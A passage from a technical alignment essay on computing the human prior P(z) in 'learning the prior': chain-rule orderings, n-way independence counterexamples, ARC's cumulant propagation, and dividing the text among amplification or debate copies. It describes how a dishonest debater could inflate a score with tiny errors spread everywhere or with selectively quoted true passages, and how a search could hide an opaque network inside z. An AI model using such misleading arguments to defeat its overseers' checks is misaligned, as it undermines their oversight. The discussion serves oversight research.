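| 2 | Thick coats, given sled dogs: 0.9 | Stamina, given thick coats: 0.75 |
| 3 | Stamina, given sled dogs: 0.9 | Groups, given thick coats and stamina: 0.84 |
| 4 | Groups, given sled dogs: 0.9 | Sled dogs, given all three traits: 0.964 |
| Product | 0.3645 | 0.3645 |

With the sled claim first, no judge needs to see more than one other statement, and a person can answer each question directly, such as how likely a sled dog is to have a thick coat. With the sled claim last, the judge of "stamina" has to notice that thick coats suggest a sled dog, raise the probability of a sled dog from 0.5 to 0.75, and then average over the two possibilities. The judge of the sled claim has to weigh all three traits together, and would have to read fifty statements if the text listed fifty traits.

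*Heckerthoughts* (2023) has a similar example with five variables for detecting credit-card fraud. When the fraud variable comes first, the network can omit many of the ten possible links between variables, but the reverse order requires all ten. Trying every order soon becomes impossible, since even twenty statements can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. *Heckerthoughts* recommends asking people what causes what, because they can often answer easily and the causes usually reveal which variables are independent. For a hypothesis text, this suggests putting causes and general principles before their consequences, as many textbooks do.

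A good order exists only if the text contains the statement that ties the others together. Suppose z lists the three traits but never mentions sleds. Then no order makes the traits independent of one another, because the labellers still suspect a common cause. Adding the sled claim solves this and lowers the score only slightly, from −0.97 to −1.01 nats. But a search that optimizes only the score would omit the claim to gain 0.04 nats, making the text harder to judge. Developers may need to reward explicit connecting claims separately, or have the predictor supply them when it scores a text.

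### Interactions of any complexity

A commenter raised a broader objection with Barnes, saying they had no idea how to assign a prior to a conjunction of many big claims, "even in theory". They argued that nobody could calculate it recursively because the components of z might interact in arbitrarily complicated ways.

The chain rule calculates exactly this probability recursively, however complicated the interactions are, so the objection is mistaken if taken literally. But recursion normally helps because each step leaves smaller problems than the one before. Here each step leaves a shorter text and also a conditional score that may depend on everything in that text. If the interactions are complicated enough, judging the last piece is as hard as judging the whole library. The commenter is right about this difficulty, and the chain rule does not remove it.

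Barnes replied that amplification "helps a bit". She added that people don't need to calculate the prior directly if they can tell whether a change to z makes it better or worse. This suggestion matters mainly for the search. She was not sure how serious the problem would be in practice, and did not know what Christiano thought about it.

Amplification can help score a statement that depends on many others. Suppose z gives the number of huskies in each of a thousand districts and then the national total. Each figure may look plausible alone, but given all the district figures, the total is either certainly right or certainly wrong, so its conditional score depends on a thousand other statements. Putting the total first doesn't help, because the last district figure then depends on the total and the other 999 district figures.

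But copies of the predictor can add the thousand figures in groups of ten, then add the subtotals in groups of ten, and so on. This takes 111 small additions, and no copy has to read all the figures. If z includes the subtotals as statements, each has only ten parents, and so does the total. Correct subtotals don't lower the prior of z, because they are certain given the figures they come from. A term that depends on the whole text can therefore still be easy to work out if small intermediate results carry everything that matters from one part to the next.

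Amplification relies on such intermediate results, and nobody has shown that all the interactions in a useful library would have them. A contradiction among a thousand rules might appear only at the end of a long derivation using all of them, with no suspicious partial result before it. A judge might never find the contradiction, and then nothing would steer the search away from it. Irving worried about a more ordinary case, in which a network produces long chains of statements that each differ slightly from the last, so that no small set of parents is enough.

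## Dependence that spreads across many statements

In *Learning the smooth prior*, written in 2021, Irving traced his worry about long chains of similar statements to how neural networks represent sentences.

### From huskies to tomatoes

Irving puts an ellipsis between the husky paraphrases and the tomato claim. A network that generates sentences usually has a latent space, a continuous space in which each point corresponds to a sentence. Someone can find the points for "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "Tomatoes are usually red", draw a line between them, and have the network write out the sentences at a thousand evenly spaced points along it. Each sentence differs only slightly from the one before, so neighbouring sentences are almost certain to be true or false together, but the sentences at the two ends are unrelated.

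This is the interpolation problem. Irving thinks any method of computing log P(z) would also have to work for arbitrary sets of statements, including sets drawn from such a line. The probabilities come from people, so people and models together would need a procedure for judging these sets, and he did not see one.

Lines like this exist in practice. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes a 2015 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which the sentences along the way were almost always grammatical, and nearby ones often shared a topic and vocabulary. Halfway between "amazing, isn't it?" and "i couldn't do it", the sentence "i can't do it" appeared next to "i can do it". The experiment shows that two sentences can be close together in latent space because they use the same words, even though they contradict each other. A program that used closeness to choose which passages to compare would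 find this pair, but a judge would still have to read both to learn whether they agree. The model was primitive by today's standards, so the experiment doesn't show how often a current model would reverse itself.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that sorting the statements into tightly connected clusters won't help, because the clusters won't be independent of one another. Anyone can take a statement from each of two clusters and generate one in between that is somewhat correlated with both.

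### A chain of a thousand statements

For example, suppose the line from huskies to tomatoes has 1,000 statements, each with a 0.9 probability of being true. If a statement is true, the next one is false with probability 0.0005. If it is false, the next one is true with probability 0.0045. The probability stays at 0.9 along the whole line because 0.9 × 0.0005 equals 0.1 × 0.0045. Suppose also that the sequence is a Markov chain, meaning that once we know whether a statement is true, the probability of the next one doesn't depend on the earlier ones.

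The correlation between two statements is multiplied by 0.995 for each step between them. The husky and tomato statements, at the two ends, are 999 steps apart, so their correlation is 0.007. The probability that both are true is 0.811, compared with 0.81 if they were independent. The probability that all 1,000 statements are true is 0.9 × 0.9995⁹⁹⁹, or 0.546. The table compares three ways of estimating this last probability.

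| Method | Estimated probability that all are true | Score, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the 1,000 separate probabilities | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | −105.4 |
| Cut the chain into ten blocks of 100, score each block correctly and treat the blocks as independent | 0.21 | −1.55 |
| Score each statement given the one before it | 0.546 | −0.60 |

Adding up separate scores gives an error of 105 nats. Clusters do much better, but each of the nine cuts still adds an error of about 0.1 nats, because it gives the next statement a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.9995, its probability given its neighbour. The last method is exact and no judge has to read more than two statements, but it requires very precise judgements. If the judges said 0.999 instead of 0.9995 at every step, the resulting probability would fall to 0.33, and at 0.99 it would fall to 0.00004.

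The example also shows that the argument from the husky line has a gap. Irving wanted to rule out an assumption in the style of the Lovász local lemma, a theorem that guarantees that many unlikely errors can all be absent at once if each is independent of all but a few others. The chain violates that condition, since statement 500 still has a correlation of 0.61 with statement 600. But Irving's version of the assumption was that each statement is independent of the rest *given* a small number of neighbours, and the chain satisfies this with two, one on each side. *Notes on Learning the Prior* makes the same unsupported inference, from the fact that a network can produce any number of correlated statements to the conclusion that no small set of neighbours is enough.

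The conclusion is still probably right about real texts. Sentences about huskies can vary along several dimensions, such as size, coat, ancestry and how strongly they state the claim. Two neighbours are enough to cut off a point on a line from everything else, but a point on a grid has four neighbours in two dimensions and 600 in a latent space of 300 dimensions. Also, none of the paraphrases expresses the underlying belief exactly, so the reader learns a little more about it from each additional one. The husky traits behaved like this when the text never mentioned sleds.

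### The n-way assumption and a four-sided die

Irving replaced the idea of a few neighbours with a vaguer n-way assumption, that P(z) can be computed from the joint probabilities of all sets of n statements, for some small n. He admitted he was handwaving and did not say how to do the computation. His examples were the Wiener process, which describes the path of a particle under constant random kicks, and Gaussian processes in general, in which any set of values follows a joint normal distribution. Means and covariances determine a normal distribution, so n = 2 is enough for both. It is also enough for the chain of 1,000 statements, where a judge needs only the 999 neighbouring pairs out of 499,500 possible pairs. Irving hoped that a good choice of statements could isolate the dependence in a similar way elsewhere.

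Statements that are simply true or false don't follow a normal distribution, and for them the assumption is false if taken literally. *Notes on Learning the Prior* refutes it with one roll of a fair four-sided die. Here are two sets of three events:

| | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each event | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of each pair together | 1/4 | 1/4 |
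| Probability of all three together | 1/4 | 0 |

Only the events in the left-hand column can all occur together, which happens on a roll of 1. The two columns have the same single and pairwise probabilities, so those probabilities alone can't distinguish them.

The same thing can happen in a text about huskies. Suppose Rex, Bo and Sky are puppies, each equally likely to be male or female. One text claims that Rex and Bo are the same sex, that Bo and Sky are, and that Rex and Sky are. Any two of these claims imply the third, so all three are true with probability 1/4. Another text claims that the puppies in each pair are different sexes. Any two of its claims are both true with probability 1/4, but all three can't be true because there are only two sexes. A judge who compares passages two at a time would miss this contradiction.

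Raising n doesn't help. Suppose eleven puppies sit in a ring and the text claims, for each one, that it differs in sex from the next. The eleven claims can't all be true, because the sex has to change an even number of times around the ring to get back to where it started. But any ten of the claims are independent, and the probability that all ten are true is 1/1,024. If the text claimed instead that each puppy is the same sex as the next, any ten claims would again have a probability of 1/1,024, and so would all eleven. A similar ring causes the same problem for any other n.

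These examples use claims that are as likely to be false as true. A plausible text leaves less room for error, at least when it is short. If three statements each have a probability of 0.9 and each pair has 0.81, the probability that all three are true must lie between 0.72 and 0.73. But the room for error grows with the number of statements. For 1,000 statements with the same single and pairwise probabilities, even exact knowledge of all 499,500 pairs only limits the probability that all are true to between zero and about 0.009. Independence would give a score of −105.4 nats, while the true score could be anywhere from minus infinity to −4.7.

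Shah proposed a slightly different assumption, that the probability of one statement given all the others can be computed from its probability given only n others. Irving replied that this version requires more than P(z) and uses sets of n + 1 statements, though it is similar in spirit. The puppy example is also a counterexample to this version. The probability that Rex and Sky are of different sexes stays at 1/2 if we learn only that Rex and Bo are, or only that Bo and Sky are, but it falls to 0 if we learn both.

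### Whether a false assumption can still be useful

Irving did not need the assumption to be exactly true. He points out that people already cope with complicated bodies of claims by basing an argument on a few statements whose connections they can think through. But an opponent can choose the statements. Someone who picked ten consecutive statements from the chain and disguised their similarity could argue that the probability of all ten being true is only 0.35, when it is actually 0.90. Irving calls such strategies "lying with statistics".

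Shah expected this weakness to get worse as AI systems become more capable. If an assumption is only approximately true, some misleading arguments will exploit the gap, and a system that searches through enough arguments will eventually find one. Shah saw three ways out:

1. Show that there are no such arguments, either because the assumption is in fact true or because something stops a system from using it where the system knows it fails.
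2. Show that such arguments do no harm, for example because they affect only the prior and a slightly wrong prior doesn't matter in practice.
3. Increase n as the systems become more intelligent, so that the chance of finding a misleading argument stays very low.

The puppy claims make the second option hard to accept, because in their case the mistake is giving a respectable score to a text that can't be true. Increasing n soon requires too much computation, since ten million passages form about 50 trillion pairs and 170 billion billion triples. A larger n would also still miss longer contradictions, as the ring of puppies shows.

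Irving chose a softened form of the first option, though he said he might instead conclude that learning the prior doesn't work. He denied that a sufficiently intelligent system must find a hole in any assumption that isn't exactly true. The scheme needs enough slack for a weaker version of the assumption to hold, but the slack doesn't have to grow without limit as the system gets more intelligent. His example was floating-point arithmetic, in which computers round every number to a fixed number of digits. A calculation is backward stable if its result is the exact answer for inputs very close to the ones it received. No system, however intelligent, can find inputs that break this guarantee, even though the computer never uses exact real numbers. Shah agreed.

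The reply is correct, but its standard is hard to meet. Mathematicians can prove that an algorithm is backward stable, but nobody has proved anything comparable for prior scores. The equivalent guarantee would be that a total built from small sets is the exact score for slightly different judgements. The puppy example shows that this doesn't hold in general, since the pairwise judgements are exactly right for both texts, yet one text scores −1.4 nats and the other minus infinity. A margin of 1/4 in probability would cover both texts, but the search uses the logarithm, where no finite margin would.

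Irving recognized that choosing a safety margin would require understanding how the assumption fails. *Notes on Learning the Prior* turns this into a research question about which patterns of dependence produce counterexamples like the die. The post doesn't attempt to classify these patterns, but a classification might let developers design z so that it cannot contain them, or prove that every misleading argument has a much simpler rebuttal.

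Irving doubts that amplification or debate can practically reproduce essentially the whole structure that a neural network uses, as Christiano hopes. He would rather have a way to cut off questions that nobody can resolve and admit uncertainty about them, and he hopes that enough questions could be resolved to make losing the rest tolerable. In a later comment under *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he wrote that if a model's knowledge is partly statistical, he did not see how to communicate it to people without some simplifying assumption. He saw two remaining routes to safety. Either probabilities from an n-way assumption come close enough to what the model has learned for safety margins to cover the gap, or researchers restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret. For the second, he had in mind something like eliciting latent knowledge, a line of research on getting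 models to report what they know.

### Assuming independence until someone objects

Another approach is to start with the independence score, which may be badly wrong, and correct it whenever someone notices a connection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study this kind of reasoning in mathematics in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Their presumption is that if we have estimates of P(A) and P(B) and know nothing about how A and B are related, we should estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B), and revise this if we later notice a relationship.

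The main example concerns twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, so presuming independence gives a probability of about 1/ln² N that x and x + 2 are both prime. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. After this and all other known corrections, the estimate is about 30 per cent higher than the original. Other estimates change far more. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

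Christiano and colleagues have a version of the paraphrase case. Suppose the output of a logical circuit is 1 only if k intermediate values are all 1, and that each is 1 half the time with no apparent connection to the others. The initial estimate is 2⁻ᵏ. If someone proves that two of the values are almost always equal, the estimate should double. For the four husky paraphrases and the tomato claim, the procedure would go as follows:

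| What judges have noticed so far | Estimated probability that all five are true |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.590 |
| The second husky statement repeats the first | 0.656 |
| The third repeats the second | 0.729 |
| The fourth repeats the third | 0.81 |

Each correction requires a judge to read only two statements, and a usable estimate is available at every stage. The estimate is provisional, and anyone who thinks it is wrong has to point to the passages that change it. Nobody has to certify that a statement has no other connections, which a judge in the Bayesian network could not check.

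Christiano and colleagues quote a rule from the mathematician Terence Tao for what to assume by default once someone has noticed a connection. If some events are correlated for an obvious reason, and no further correlation is suspected, we should treat them as independent given whatever causes the correlation. The labellers treated thick coats, stamina and living in groups this way once they knew that huskies were sled dogs.

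But a provisional score can be far from the truth for a long time. The chain of 1,000 statements starts at −105.4 nats and needs 999 corrections. The impossible puppy text starts at −2.1 nats, and someone has to notice all three of its claims together, because no remark about only two would change the score. An honest argument can also make an estimate worse, as Christiano and colleagues show with three unknown numbers, each either +1 or −1. The initial estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that one of them is +1 raises the estimate to 1, although the other two may both be −1, which would make the real sum −1. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who looks for misleading arguments can usually find them. A debater could raise the score of a bad library without saying anything false, by pointing out only the passages that support each other.

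Correcting the joint probabilities of some pairs of statements can make the default for another pair inconsistent with those corrections. Suppose three statements about huskies each have a probability of 0.9, and judges have noticed that the second is nearly equivalent to each of the others, with a joint probability of 0.895 in both cases. Nobody has compared the first and third, so the presumption of independence gives them a joint probability of 0.81. But the judges' corrections imply that this probability is at least 0.895 + 0.895 − 0.9, or 0.89.

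Christiano and colleagues found this fault in their method, cumulant propagation. A joint cumulant measures the part of a relationship among several quantities that relationships among fewer of them don't explain. For two quantities, it is their covariance. The method keeps track of the cumulants that someone has pointed out and sets the rest to zero. In one example, X, Y and Z each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and Y has a covariance of 0.9 with each of the others. If no one has pointed out the covariance of X and Z, the method sets it to zero and calculates an average of −1.2 for (X − 2Y + Z)², but the average of a square can't be negative.

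In that example they preferred to multiply the two known covariances, which gives 0.81 for the missing one. The same rule applies to the chain of 1,000 statements, where the correlation between the ends is the product of the correlations along the way. They knew no repair for relationships among more than two quantities that avoided an exponential increase in computation. They also regarded guessing a three-way probability from pairwise ones as the largest obstacle to formalizing this kind of reasoning. Setting unnoticed three-way cumulants to zero gives both puppy texts a probability of 1/8, halfway between the correct answers. That is a sensible guess for someone who doesn't know which text they have, but it doesn't reveal the contradiction.

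### What ARC has done with the idea

By 2025 ARC had a more specific target, the matching sampling principle, which it set out in *Competing with sampling*. For any type of neural network, there should be a method that estimates the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in a similar amount of time. The method may use a short explanation of the network's structure, but it may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. In ARC's motivating example, a detector reports a catastrophe only when all three of a set of independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the probability of a report. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

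ARC has solved a problem quite similar to calculating P(z). Given k random directions in a high-dimensional space, the problem is to find how likely a random vector is to lie on the positive side of all of them. ARC takes the k conditions one at a time. After each, it replaces the result so far with the best approximation by a simple polynomial, so the amount of information carried forward stays small. Copies of a predictor working through a library would also need to pass on a short summary that preserves what matters. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies the same general approach to other problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

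Cumulant propagation has also improved. *Competing with sampling* reported early success in estimating the average output of random multilayer perceptrons, simple networks of fully connected layers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) then showed that the method beats sampling in theory and in tests, which included networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. It does this without running the network on any inputs. ARC has since started a public contest to improve these algorithms.

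All these successes depend on randomness. In a wide network with random weights, relationships among many units at once are small enough to ignore, so something like the n-way assumption holds. That assumption may fail once the network is trained. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work even for a two-layer network whose second layer has been trained, because the largest cumulants may then involve many quantities at a time. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the 2026 result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, with the step to trained networks still to come and likely to be much harder. A hypothesis text is more like a trained network in this respect, because a search picks it for its score.

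One ARC researcher, giving his own view in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), describes the aim as breaking a large object into pieces "that can't conspire against you". He argues that the pieces must be independent as well as simple, because a network could be deceptive even if no single neuron is. When independence fails, he expects there to be a structural reason that someone could point out and the estimator could use. But he says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding and using such structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

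Even a complete solution might not transfer to the human prior. An algorithm would read the explanations ARC has in mind, so they could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. That works for a network's average output, which is a mathematical fact regardless of whether anyone understands the explanation. But the human prior consists of what people find plausible, so a person, or a model that accurately imitates one, has to recognize when two passages support each other.

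## Dividing the text among copies of the predictor

Christiano proposed using amplification or debate to score a library-sized z, but he didn't explain how either would divide the work. An obvious way, based on the chain rule, is to keep cutting the text in half.

### A tree of copies

Suppose z has 2²⁰ statements, about a million, in a fixed order. Amplification could score it as follows:

1. A root copy of the predictor splits z into a first half, z₁, and a second half, z₂.
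2. It asks one copy for log P(z₁) and another for log P(z₂ | z₁).
3. Each of those copies splits its own half and asks two more copies the same kind of question. The second quarter is scored given the first, the third given the first two, and so on.
4. After 20 splits, each copy has one statement and gives it the conditional score that a person would give.
5. Every copy that split a block adds the two scores it gets back and passes the sum up. The root's sum is log P(z).

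This takes 1,048,576 calls to score statements and 1,048,575 to split blocks and add scores, about 2.1 million in all. If all the copies on one level run at the same time, the calculation goes down 20 levels and back up.

The earlier four claims about huskies, with the sled claim first, give a small example. The root copy gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for sled dogs and thick coats, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for stamina and living in groups given the first two. The product is 0.3645, as before. But if the copies scoring the last two claims don't receive the sled claim, they return 0.45 instead of 0.81. The root then gets 0.2025, and the score is 0.59 nats too low.

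Each round of training can use one step of decomposition instead of the whole tree, as in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues. Here, developers would pick a block of z, split it in two, score each half with the current predictor and train the next predictor to give the sum directly. The predictor would first learn to score single statements, then pairs, then blocks of four, until one call was enough for the whole text. The training questions would have to include blocks of every size because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, training must cover the subquestions as well as the questions of interest.

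Tiny errors still add up, and here the predictor can make one at every block as well as at every statement.

### What each copy has to know about the rest of the text

The copy that scores the last statement has to assume more than a million others are true. Developers could give it the text itself, summaries, or pointers to passages it can open.

| What a copy receives besides its own statement | Amount | Main weakness |
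|---|---|---|
| All the earlier statements | about 524,000 on average | Far too much to read |
| One summary for each earlier block | at most 20 summaries | Details are missing |
| Pointers to the earlier text | whatever the copy opens | The copy may not open the right passage |

If every copy read the full earlier text, the copies would read about 550 billion statements in total, counting repeats. With summaries they read much less, because the tree has already grouped the earlier text into blocks. Each time the path from the root to a statement takes the second half of a block, the copy reads a summary of the first half. This happens at most 20 times, so with 100-word summaries no copy reads more than 2,000 words of context.

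But the summary of z₁ has to condense 524,288 statements into those 100 words, and the copy writing it doesn't know which later statements the summary will help to judge. The summary would probably mention that huskies are sled dogs and leave out that they shed their undercoats in May. If the second half of z includes the statement that they shed in October, the copy scoring that statement sees no conflict. Better writing can't solve this, because a 100-word summary must omit most of the details.

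A copy could request a summary relevant to its statement, such as everything in z₁ about when huskies shed. Producing that summary from scratch takes another tree of copies over the earlier text. If every copy with a single statement did this, the number of calls would grow from two million to about a trillion. To avoid this, the predictor would have to learn to answer such requests in one call, which it can do only if it has already learned the text's contents.

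The models in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues worked in roughly this way. The model that chose subquestions never saw the whole context, such as a complete list of the links in a network. But the model that answered them first encoded all of it, then reused the encoding for many questions, which made training about ten times faster. The experiments therefore don't test whether a group of readers can succeed when none of them has read everything. Their contexts also contained only dozens or hundreds of facts, so they don't show whether a model could encode a library well enough to notice two incompatible shedding dates.

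Pointers make it unnecessary to decide in advance what to keep. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who published Irving's notes with his own comments, suggests in *Learning the smooth prior* that a transcript could contain links like those on a web page. A person would still read only a small part, but could pass a link back to the model and ask for help with the linked text. A short message could then refer to a text of any length.

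Hubinger says that pointers greatly extend what amplification can solve in principle, from EXPTIME to R. EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and R contains every problem that some program is guaranteed to solve eventually. He calls the practical implications "very unclear". They seem modest for P(z), because a computer can easily add up a million scores, and the hard part is getting the right passages to the right judge.

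A pointer helps only if somebody follows it. The copy scoring the October claim might search z₁ for "shed" and miss a passage saying that huskies "blow their coats in late spring". It also has no particular reason to keep looking once the claim seems plausible. Debate assigns the search to an opponent who gains from finding the passage.

### Following one disagreement

A debate can also skip most of the tree, because it examines only a part that someone disputes. In Shah's example, one debater puts P(z) at 10⁻³⁰ and the other at 10⁻²⁴. They agree on 10⁻¹³ for the first half, so they turn to the second half and keep splitting whatever they dispute. With 2²⁰ statements, 20 rounds narrow the dispute to a single statement.

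A program can check that each debater's figures multiply correctly. A person then has to settle only the figure for the last sentence, and whichever debater got it wrong must also have the wrong total. The person has checked only one path through a tree of two million calls, so the 10⁻¹³ on which the debaters agreed remains unchecked. If both debaters are versions of the same model, they may share a mistake in that figure, and the debate will never examine it.

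The method works very well when the disagreement comes from one sentence. The two totals differ by a factor of a million, or 13.8 nats. If one sentence accounts for all of it, one debater might give that sentence a probability of 0.99 and the other about 0.000001, and almost anyone could tell which is closer. But each split can divide the disagreement between the two halves. If the debaters always follow the half with the larger disagreement, each split is only guaranteed to preserve at least half of it.

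| Rounds completed | Statements left | Smallest disagreement that must remain, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 524,288 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.000013 |

In the worst case, the person has to decide whether a sentence has a probability of 0.99 or 0.990013, which nobody can do. A dishonest debater could therefore make a library look a million times more plausible by raising every score slightly, and the person would find nothing wrong with whichever sentence the debate ended on. Bisection makes a large local error easy to find, but it gives little protection against a small error that occurs everywhere. This is a numerical version of an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that nobody can locate.

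### The dispute over the last sentence

Even a large disagreement about one sentence may be hard to settle, because its score depends on other parts of z. In Shah's example, one debater claims that nothing else in z materially changes the 0.99 probability that a husky is a type of dog.

Irving objected in *Learning the smooth prior* that most of this protocol doesn't involve a human. The models divide the text themselves, then ask a person about one or two statements at the end. He argued that if such answers are enough to reconstruct P(z), the protocol seems to assume that the probabilities of pairs determine the probability of the whole, which is the n-way assumption with n = 2.

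Shah replied that the debaters would go on arguing about the sentence, and could quote the rest of z as they might quote any large outside resource, such as a library. He thought that if this was impossible or needed a special assumption, the same should be true of debates on ordinary questions.

Irving rejected the inference because people may be able to judge debates on some questions and not on others, so a failure on P(z) wouldn't show that debate fails everywhere. He compared this with PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, where a fast procedure for judging debates can work for some problems without working for all of them. Neither he nor Shah could describe a debate over the last sentence. Irving took this as evidence that a suitable protocol may not exist, or at least that finding one would take work.

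Irving is right that nobody has produced such a transcript, but the charge that the protocol assumes n = 2 seems too strong. A debater who says nothing else matters is making a claim about the whole text, and the opponent can refute it by quoting one passage that does matter. If three passages matter only in combination, the opponent can quote all three.

The debaters can also introduce statements that aren't in z. In the example of eleven puppies in a ring, z contains the claims that each puppy differs in sex from the next, which are contradictory only when all eleven are taken together. A debater can argue that the first ten claims imply that puppies 1 and 11 are the same sex, which contradicts the last claim, that they differ. If the opponent disputes the implication, the debater can split it into two smaller ones, that claims 1 to 5 imply that puppies 1 and 6 differ, and that claims 6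 to 10 imply that puppies 6 and 11 differ. The judge never has to consider more than a few statements at once, and the same approach would expose the contradiction in a ring of 1,000,001 puppies.

So a debate can go beyond any fixed n when short intermediate conclusions connect the passages. It still needs a debater who notices the contradiction, and it does badly when the connection consists of many weak hints. Suppose a thousand anecdotes in z each make it slightly more likely that huskies are stubborn, and together they raise the log probability by 5 nats. A debater could quote many anecdotes without finding one that changes the judge's mind. If the debater claims that the first 500 add 2.5 nats and the opponent denies it, repeatedly splitting the claim leads to a single anecdote that adds 0.005 nats.

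*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that any debate or recursive procedure has to end in arguments simple enough for a person to evaluate. This applies to both methods, and whether useful libraries can meet the requirement is partly an empirical question.

### Experiments with readers who see only one part

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell if a claim about a text is true. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotes, even if it was false. A second expert who had also read the review added quotes meant to undermine each step.

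Judges who hadn't read the review then each evaluated a single step. Some saw a subclaim with its quotes and said how likely the subclaim was. Others had to assume all the subclaims were true and say how likely the main claim was, which is the same kind of conditional judgement the tree for P(z) requires. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The experiment collected 2,722 judgements.

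| | Claim alone | Claim with quotes | Claim with subclaims and quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Correct overall | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Divided judgement therefore did better than guessing, and it rejected nearly all the false claims but also more than half of the true ones. Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, separately for each column, which makes the results look better than they should. Judges who saw only the claim knew nothing useful, yet their column reaches 55 per cent. Under another reasonable rule, which took the median judgement for each step and required it to exceed 75 per cent, the trees with subclaims also fell to 55 per cent. The data don't show whether adding subclaims made a real difference.

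The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film features "a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review. Ought describes the general pattern as a claim whose probability is above 0.6 given the quote and below 0.1 given the whole text. In a prior score, that drop is at least 1.8 nats, and no 200-character quote would have corrected the error.

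Some true claims failed for the opposite reason. In one review, a paragraph describes a series of small humiliations that the film's heroine suffers. No single sentence is much evidence of whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable. The husky anecdotes would cause the same difficulty.

Judges also tended to overlook missing evidence. For one claim, the subclaims established that a reviewer was glad a banned film had spread and that the film made political statements. They didn't establish that the reviewer was glad the political statements had spread, and the reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert saw the gap but could use only quotes, and no quote shows that something is absent. Ought proposed letting experts make their own claims in rebuttals. That would allow the kind of intermediate statement that exposes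 the contradiction among the puppies, but the experiment didn't test it.

These problems arose in texts of about a page, with quotes chosen by people who had read every word. A library would be much harder, because its contradictions can be hundreds of volumes apart and nobody has read it all. However, the trees had at most two layers and the judges had little training. Ought expected deeper trees to do better and hoped eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books.

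Deciding what each person should see is a substantial task in itself. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes Mosaic, a web app in which participants answered questions by asking subquestions. The update presents "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?" as a question the system might have to answer about itself, and predicts that this kind of reasoning will be critical. The same question arises in a tree that scores P(z) whenever a copy of the predictor needs context.

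Ought also built Relay, an app that let participants divide problems however they liked. One player recalled that reading a problem and everything others had tried could take the full ten minutes they had, leaving no time to add anything. The player did best when the notes ended with a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the whole problem. A commenter on *Solving Math Problems by Relay* concluded that the experiment revealed little about the larger scientific question. The groups struggled, but it was unclear whether the cause was the problems, the teams or the software.

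Failures like these are weak evidence against dividing work in general. One commenter on Ought's work pointed out that a few people without automation wouldn't be expected to solve hard problems this way, since Ought itself had talked about much larger trees with machine help. The successes are also weak evidence, and none of them involved a task like judging the plausibility of a library.

### When every part makes sense and the whole does not

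Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of amplification, has a more basic objection, which starts from John Searle's thought experiment. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Searle argued that the man doesn't understand Chinese, so the room doesn't either. Yudkowsky believes that the room could understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. But if the man can't read the messages, his taste in restaurants has no effect on what the room orders. In the same way, the good judgement of many small copies can affect only what the copies understand.

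His example was a team whose members start with only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stop. He asked how such a team could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. He suspected that the team could do it only by carrying out steps of a larger program that none of its members understood, in which case none of them could tell whether the program was doing something harmful.

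A hypothesis text could exploit this. Suppose z contains a neural network written out as a million statements, each giving one number. If the copies treat a thousand values as equally likely for each number, each statement scores −6.9 nats and the whole network scores −6.9 million. But if D has a billion questions and the network improves each prediction by 0.01 nats on average, it gains 10 million nats, so including it raises z's total score by 3.1 million. z then relies on the kind of opaque network that the scheme was supposed to replace. Even if every copy scores its statements correctly, none sees enough of the network to detect the problem.

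Christiano answered that he had never argued that a system with good parts must be good. Harmful behaviour comes from particular optimization pressures, so he planned to start with weak agents that don't create those pressures and combine them in ways that don't either. This helps less with P(z), because the search for a high-scoring z applies strong pressure from outside the tree. Christiano also agreed that well-behaved agents can together carry out a harmful optimization, and that amplification works only if it avoids this.

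The chain rule partly answers this objection, because correct conditional scores add up to the correct total even if nobody understands the whole text. The objection still applies to the individual scores. To score a statement correctly, a copy has to grasp what the earlier text implies about it, and in some subjects this takes far more study than a short run allows.

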